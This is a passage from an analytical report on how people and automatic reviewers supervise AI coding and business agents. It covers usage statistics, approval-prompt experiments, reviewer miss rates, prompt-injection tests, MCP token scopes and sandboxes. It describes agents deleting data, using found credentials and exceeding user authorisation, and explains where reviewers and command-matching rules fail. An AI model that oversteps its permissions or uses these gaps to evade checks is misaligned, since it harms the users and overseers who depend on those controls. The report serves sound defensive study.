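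Deciding how long to keep the full log is harder. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Some approved customers can arrange for the company to store nothing. These limits protect privacy, but Wu's backup failure lasted 60 days, and OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's access to the Medicare portal. With a 30-day log, the record of how either incident began would have been deleted before anyone started looking.

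## Usage records and surveys of supervision in practice

Companies that run agents have records of ordinary sessions as well as failures, and a few have published figures from these records. Other researchers have surveyed the people who build or use agents.

### Anthropic's records

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code supplied complete sessions, so the researchers could measure how long the agent worked and when its user stepped in. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies run Claude models in their own agents, covers more kinds of work. But the researchers couldn't link API requests into sessions, so they analysed a random sample of 998,481 separate tool calls.

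Claude reads a sample of the conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. To protect users' privacy, the researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains little evidence either way. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, such errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the answers with the text.

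At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

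The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models are probably not the only reason. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users brought different work.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Calls on the most complex tasks showed human involvement less often (67%) than calls on the simplest (87%).

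Only 0.8% of the API calls appeared irreversible, but the risk accumulates over a long task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 40 calls would have a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible call.

### What automatic approval means

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as showing that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers accept fewer interruptions, but its argument is reasonable. If users who see too many prompts approve them blindly, removing the prompts may reduce protection only slightly.

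The same figures could also come from people paying less attention. A user who has watched hundreds of sessions end well has less reason to watch the next one, as Bainbridge's account of automation would predict. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because longer turns give users more time to interrupt. If a user interrupts 5% of one-minute turns and is equally likely to interrupt in each minute, doubling the length of the turns raises the rate to almost 10% without any increase in vigilance. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more corrections, as Anthropic acknowledges.

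Users interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than safety. Claude's analysis of 500,000 interruptions found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and stepped in when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't distinguish users who stopped a deletion from users who preferred a different programming library.

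Experience may not have changed anyone's habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Those who had bad results may have stopped using it.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know which turns contained a harmful action and whether the user stopped it. Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and ten turns contain a harmful action. Users might stop nine of the ten, or only about one if they interrupt at random, and the interruption rate would be 9% in both cases. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits changed, and assigning approval settings at random would show whether the settings had an effect.

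Future records will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automatic reviewer would replace manual approval of each action as the default on several plans. After the change, a session without manual approval on those plans no longer indicates that the user chose to turn it off.

### Later and independent records

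Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A user's message typically set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

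People who knew the subject well delegated more. A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view of experienced users, since those who delegated more were also better able to judge the result. But the study excluded sessions that ran without a person, which make up a substantial share of use and probably receive the least supervision.

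In *SWE-chat*, researchers outside Anthropic (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. The dataset is smaller than Anthropic's but more open, and about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, closer to Anthropic's figure for new users than to its figure for experienced ones. They objected to the agent's work in another 45.7% of turns, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

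These users therefore did most of their supervising after the agent had stopped. That works well for code, which a programmer can reject before using it, but a correction after a payment or a deletion may come too late. The longest turns were similar in length to Anthropic's, and one in 1,000 lasted almost an hour. The programmers were volunteers working on public projects, so they may have been more careful, or more adventurous, than people working on a company's private systems.

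SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent records, gives some indication of whether users are present. Users replied within five minutes about 80% of the time when a Claude agent was waiting for them, and about 70% of the time when Codex was. A slow reply doesn't prove that the user had left, because they might have been testing the result. But if many of the users who replied slowly were elsewhere, they could not have been watching for a mistake in the last few minutes of the agent's turn.

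Agents are even harder to watch when several run at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in OpenAI's Codex records that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Vaughan (2026), summarising those records in an article of the same name, reports that 28.6% of the OpenAI workers who used Codex regularly oversaw five or more agents at the same time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its heaviest internal users generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. To reach that total in a ten-hour day, a person would need six agents running throughout. They could check the results but could hardly follow each action as it happened.

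OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and these figures measure activity rather than supervision. Still, they suggest that "watching and intervening" can range from following one agent closely to glancing at six.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Logs cannot show how closely someone read a request before approving it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about this in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

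This result fits part of each explanation. These developers were not generally careless, and many may have decided that the finished code was the best thing to check. But reviewing code cannot reveal every harmful action, because an agent can delete a file outside the project or send a password to a website without changing any of the code the developer later reads.

The 61% figure counts developers who approve at least one type of action without close review. For some of them, that type may be only requests to read files, which are often harmless (though not when the file contains a key), so the figure does not show how many approve deletions blindly. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, so this difference does not show that hearing about them makes people careless.

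The survey also depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey service, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed them too quickly. Many respondents found supervision mentally demanding even though agents had reduced their overall workload. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers described agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

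### Agents that businesses deploy

Businesses often supervise their agents more tightly than individual programmers do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, concentrating on 86 whose systems were in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

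In interviews, teams described how they set these limits. Sixteen of the 20 used fixed workflows. One agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it cannot change the live system. At a third company, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out.

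Ten steps is close to the average number of actions a Claude Code user sets off with one message, so the difference may depend more on what the agent can do during those steps than on how many it takes. Ten steps of reading records can do much less damage than one command on a live database. A limit on steps also doesn't show what the person checks when the agent stops.

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of systems relied on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users checked whether the output was correct. The figure includes checks during development as well as in daily use, so it is not the share of agents' actions that people reviewed. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 57% to 86%.

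The survey respondents were not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited them through events on AI agents and their own professional networks, and focused on teams with working systems. They present the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The work received gifts from companies that sell AI products or services, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP. The answers date from 2025, and businesses may have loosened their limits on agents since then as models improved.

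A survey of people who build agents will miss an agent that an employee connects to a company account without telling anyone. To supervise such agents, an organisation needs an inventory of all its agents, listing each one's credentials and the person responsible for it. Because an organisation cannot report agents it doesn't know about, a survey of inventories would have to check them against actual accounts.

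### What developers disclose about safeguards

Deployers can rarely find out how much supervision a product allows before choosing it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

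| What the index found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
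| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

Supervision varies greatly with the kind of product. Command-line agents usually ask before editing files or running commands, whereas browser agents tend to ask only before steps such as making payments and logging in. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Business platforms often let the deployer decide whether to require approval. HubSpot's agents, for example, require it by default when someone sets them up, but an agent triggered by a change to a record can run without it.

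Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so a product with a missing entry may still have a good safeguard that the company never described, and a documented stop button may work too slowly to prevent a loss. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that can only write code and those that companies build for their own use, so it covers few of the systems in the surveys of developers and businesses.

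### Supervision and harm

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 file-damage reports, and in 28% of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The collection had no comparison with ordinary use, which usage records can provide. Anthropic found automatic approval in about 20% of new users' sessions and more than 40% of experienced users' sessions. On these figures, automatic approval is no more common among reported failures than in ordinary use.

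This is weak evidence that automatic approval is safe. The reports cover several products over two years, while Anthropic's figures cover one product over a few months. People who approve everything may also give their agents different work or be too embarrassed to report a loss.

Baumann and colleagues come closer to connecting supervision with harm. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code in a session, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. Users kept 65% of the agent's work in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The researchers note that the agent's work may have suited the task better, or that users may have examined it less. They did not measure how carefully users read the code.

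To compare the two directly, researchers would record each session's approval setting and whether the agent did anything that someone later had to reverse. If harmful actions occurred in one session in 1,000 with manual approval and two in 1,000 without it, researchers would need about 23,500 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lamp shop could not collect that many in a reasonable time, but Anthropic or OpenAI could.

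## Experiments on approval prompts and automatic reviewers

A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows a shell command, and the person has to judge from the command's text whether running it would do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automatic reviewers that make this decision instead. Several experiments have measured how often people and these reviewers approve harmful actions.

### Why people approve harmful requests

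Coding agents produce many approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex agent, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

Many users avoid approval prompts by writing rules that let commands run without them. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files and found that this most often happened with full access on and no sandbox or automatic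 review, according to a statement that Willison reproduced.

People who still see the prompts approve 97% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the high rate could also mean that most requests are harmless. If 999 requests in 1,000 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they read some requests, though rejecting a plan may only mean that they preferred another approach. Researchers can find out whether people notice danger only by planting a harmful request and counting how many people refuse it.

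Even an attentive person can't always tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so a person could see an identical prompt whether it will delete only files that the computer can regenerate or the source code and its history.

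### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code and is now the default on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design with examples from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and prepared a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

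The harness first applies fixed rules. A deployer can forbid an action or require a person to decide. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither do most edits inside the project folder, since a programmer can usually inspect and reverse them later. Auto mode keeps users' own narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but suspends very broad ones. None of these rules covers the deletion command, so the harness passes it to the reviewer.

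The reviewer is a separate language model that receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the tool results, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. Without those results, if the agent cancels job 123 on a shared computer, the reviewer can't check whether a search showed that the job belonged to the user or the agent guessed. A reviewer built this way for the lamp shop would not receive the order record, so it couldn't tell whether £120 was the price of one lamp or two.

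The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower second one.

Anthropic's documentation ranks the reviewer's rules by priority. Hard denials come first, and no user request can override them. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders. Other dangerous actions are soft denials, which the deployer's listed exceptions or an explicit user request can override. A request to overwrite a particular branch's history on the server authorises that action, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The reviewer should therefore block the deletion in the example, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

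After a block, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the harness ends the run.

A separate program checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes the text on.

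### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, which covers fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to go beyond those limits. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's does. It can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This could help it establish who owns job 123, but it also exposes the reviewer to any instructions planted in the tool results.

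| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and connector calls | Mainly requests to leave the sandbox |
| Material from the agent's session | User's messages and tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| After repeated denials | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
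| Miss rate in the company's own test of overeager actions | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied seven of the 720 requests in their sample of 10,000 actions. The agent found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Users therefore faced three interruptions instead of 720. The sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approved requests were harmful.

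The two miss rates in the table do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because Anthropic used real mistakes and OpenAI used invented ones, which may be easier to recognise. In Anthropic's own synthetic test, auto mode missed only 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to send data to outsiders.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published its main accuracy figures for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

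The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample. If those are also harder for a model to recognise, the miss rate over all harmful actions would be higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

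A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful (an assumption, since neither company has published the real number). Anthropic's error rates then give these results:

| | Harmful calls blocked | Harmful calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | about 850 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | about 40 |

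The second stage removes about 810 false alarms but lets through one more harmful call. Together, the two stages block about 48 calls, of which only one in six is harmful. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, that share would fall to about one in 49. A user who reviews the blocked calls will therefore find most of them harmless, and may start to override blocks as readily as they once approved prompts.

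A block doesn't prove that the reviewer prevented harm, because reviewers sometimes block harmless calls. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial even if every call is harmless.

### 1,053 testers and a planted command

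In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it.

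Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six of the commands that testers refused.

By these figures, a person would have added little as a second check. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). Testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their separate miss rates gives a combined rate of 9.5%, lower than the actual 10.4%.

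Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The drop in refusals could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random.

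The testers were not working in their own codebases, were paid to finish the work, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, and would recognise the database's name. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. These effects would have to be very large to reverse the result. If real users caught the commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch 41% of them, less than half of auto mode's rate.

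Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, paid for the study. A more serious limitation is the choice of commands. They were clearly dangerous and had replaced a request that belonged to the task, so they were probably easy to catch for a reviewer that compares each action with the user's instructions. Auto mode makes its worst errors on actions that are close to what the user asked for. The study also gives no false alarm rate for the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

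The experiment is still strong evidence that routine approval prompts offer little protection, but weaker evidence that auto mode is better than review by a careful person who knows the project. In March, Anthropic said that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". In August, it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

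### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use during May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

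These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage could still have the higher rate of harmful sessions overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. The published percentages would then imply 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode.

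Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a score of 7. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode could also be made to look worse, because people use it for longer tasks with more chances to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester experiment is better evidence because people and auto mode judged the same commands.

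### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and found a miss rate of 81%. They wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems). The four jobs were deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services, and deleting old stored files. Each request had a clear purpose, but many were vague about exactly what the agent should change. For example, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" doesn't clearly ask the agent to cancel anything, and the cluster also held similarly named jobs that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

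The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Of these, 142 were aimed at a target outside the authorised set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (20%).

The miss rate is high partly because auto mode doesn't review edits to files in the project folder, which is how the agent made 93 of its changes. In this test, some of those files stood for outside systems, such as a list of the files in cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it removed the entry from the list instead. All 51 unauthorised edits of this kind passed without review. Among the actions it did review, the reviewer missed 64 of 91, or 70%.

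Deleting stored files, one of the four jobs, produced 78 of the 115 misses. The miss rate for the other three jobs together was 64%. Few companies keep the real contents of their cloud storage in an editable list inside a project folder, but many keep settings there that control live systems, and the gap in coverage affects them.

Differences in labelling explain much of the remaining gap. Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule that counted an action as unauthorised unless its target matched the ticket, owner and environment named in the request. The rule applied even where a reasonable person might have read the request more broadly. The reviewer often lacked the information to apply this rule, because it doesn't receive the tool results that show who owns a job. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so they were more likely to be visibly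 wrong.

Another language model, Claude Opus, then compared each action with the rule. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that changing the six disputed labels lowered the miss rate only to 79.6%. However, a similar error rate across all 253 actions would mean about 30 wrong labels. Even if all 30 were authorised actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

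The 17% and 81% figures therefore don't contradict each other. In both tests, the reviewer had trouble judging how far a user's permission extends, and Ji and colleagues designed every task around that difficulty. A deployer should expect a miss rate closer to the one Ji and colleagues found when users give vague instructions in a system that also runs other people's jobs. Auto mode helped only a little in these conditions, and the agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with it, compared with 38 without any approval.

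The test used the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since added rules against some of these mistakes, such as changing resources on a shared cluster that the user didn't name. The reviewer still doesn't check edits inside the project folder.

### Reviewing effects instead of text

Auto mode judges the text of a command, so a harmful script with an innocent name can mislead it as easily as it misleads a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that sees only the text cannot tell the two apart.

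With no approval step, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 63% under auto mode. But the researchers ran auto mode's rules on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result describes the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic sells.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files it changes, what secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A reviewer then judges that record. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. It lowered the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm to 8% and blocked only 1% of the matching safe tasks. Without the record, the same reviewer blocked 62% of the safe tasks.

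Caper also did better on a broader set of 682 tasks, with harm in 6.7% of cases, compared with 14.8% for auto mode and 19.7% without approval. The researchers designed the system and one of the two tests, so an outside trial would be valuable. The method can't undo a sent email or a payment, and an attacker could write a program that does no harm until it is outside the isolated copy.

### Tests with planted instructions

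Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. On the same scenarios, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review on. A researcher later reported a successful attack outside this test set.

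The result is better evidence about the Claude models than about the automatic reviewer, because the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all approval switched off. The evidence that automatic review works is clearer for OpenAI's product, where it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so these figures may no longer apply.

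Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the test look larger than it is, because ten attempts at the same trick are closely related. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios are counted, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result. He particularly worried about malicious software that a project's instructions describe as a routine part of running its tests. The command the reviewer checks would fit the user's request, and the harm would be inside the program, as in the tasks that Wu, Chen and colleagues built.

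Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer after studying the successful attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is better evidence of general improvement than a retest on known attacks would be. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

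### Keeping a few prompts for people

A deployer can combine the two methods by letting the automatic reviewer handle most actions and sending a few dangerous kinds to a person. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule does this by forcing a prompt for a chosen type of command, even in auto mode. People would then see perhaps five prompts a day instead of hundreds, which should reduce fatigue.

Fewer prompts may not be enough, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. None of these experiments tested whether people do better when prompts are rare and state what the action would affect, such as the name of the live database and the number of rows the command would delete. An ask rule doesn't add that information, and it can fail to trigger. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not match if the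 agent puts an option between the two words.

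## Technical limits on what an agent can do or destroy

A rule that blocks commands by matching their text fails when the agent writes the same command another way. If the agent's key lacks permission to delete a database, the service rejects the request however the command is worded. This limit works whether the model has lost an instruction, obeyed an attacker or made a mistake. Other safeguards let a deployer reverse what an agent did or stop it partway through.

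### A separate identity for each agent

When an agent uses an engineer's login, as Amazon's Kiro agent did, it can do everything she can, and services record its actions under her name. An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than any employee. The deployer can also tell which requests came from the agent, and can close its account without locking the engineer out.

After the PocketOS deletion, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that every agent needs its own account. He gave no evidence that separate accounts reduce losses, though they make an agent's actions easier to trace.

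A separate account doesn't help if the agent finds a credential with more permissions and uses that instead, as the PocketOS agent did. So the deployer also has to keep other people's keys off any machine where the agent can read files.

### How MCP authorisation works

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a harness gets access to a remote connector in four steps:

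1. The harness sends a request without a token. The connector refuses it and should name the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
2. The harness finds the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens for this connector, and opens its page in the user's browser.
3. The user signs in and agrees, and the server sends the harness a token for that one connector.
4. The harness includes the token in every later request. The connector must reject any token meant for a different service.

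Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that tokens should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

These rules have large gaps. Authorisation is optional, and its steps apply only to connectors that the harness reaches over the web. A connector on the user's own computer takes its credentials from the computer's settings, and those credentials may be broad and permanent. MCP also identifies the application rather than the individual agent, so two agents running in the same harness for the same user may look identical to a connector.

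An agent's permissions also tend to grow as it works. Suppose its token only allows it to read files, and it tries to write one. The connector returns an error listing the missing scope, and the harness then requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. Combining the scopes saves the user from signing in repeatedly, but an agent that needed a dangerous permission once may keep it for every later step. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk scopes and logging each increase.

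In DelegateGuard, the system by Tran-Truong and colleagues, each grant of permissions must fall within the one it came from. MCP has a weaker rule: a connector that calls a further service must not forward the harness's token and has to obtain a separate one. This prevents a token for one service from working on another, but the separate token doesn't have to carry narrower permissions. A user might give an agent read-only access to a connector that holds a key to her whole account. Only the connector's code would then prevent the agent from changing anything.

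### One token, limited by operation and environment

Suppose the lamp shop has a second agent that maintains a test copy of its website. The shop gives this agent a token that allows it to read logs and install new code on the test site for one hour. The hosting company would treat the agent's requests as follows:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Install new code on the test site | Allowed | The token covers it |
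| Delete the test site's database | Refused | Wrong operation |
| Read the live site's logs | Refused | Wrong environment |
| Delete the live site's database | Refused | Wrong operation and environment |
| Install new code on the test site two hours later | Refused | Expired token |

Two separate checks protect the live database, so it survives even if the hosting company gets one of them wrong. The agent can still install faulty code on the test site, because its token allows any action within its permissions, including one that is wrong for the situation.

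MCP lets each connector's developer decide which scopes to offer, so a connector could support this token but doesn't have to. Railway partly supports it. Abdelwahab writes that a Railway token for one project can also be limited to one environment, such as the test site. Users of Railway's own connector choose which projects an agent can access, and receive short-lived tokens that they don't have to store on disk, which would remove one source of the stray credentials that agents find.

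### Authorisation on live connectors

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live connectors on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth, the sign-in standard behind the four steps above.

The 41% figure overstates the danger, because most of the open connectors the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records with names, addresses and telephone numbers.

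The researchers then tested 119 of the connectors that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Of these connectors, 96.6% had a flaw in how they let new applications register automatically. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

These 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 connectors with OAuth. The researchers chose only connectors that offered automatic registration, and had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. They also published in May, before the current version of MCP, which discourages automatic registration. But products take time to adopt new rules. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across the company's own products.

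Of the 119 connectors, 81 also had access to another service. A deployer whose agent uses one of these has to trust the connector's author to limit that access.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and the operating system enforces the limit. An agent confined to its project folder can't erase the user's photographs or read a login key stored elsewhere. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42% of the cases where the location of the damage was known involved files outside the project. A sandbox can't prevent damage inside the project, because the agent needs access to the project to do its job. The agent can also leak any credential that the user shares with the sandbox.

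Users turn sandboxes off because legitimate work often needs something outside them. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Many sandboxes are also hard to loosen during a task. Some set the list of visible folders when the agent starts, so adding a folder means restarting the agent. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a running program add restrictions but never remove them.

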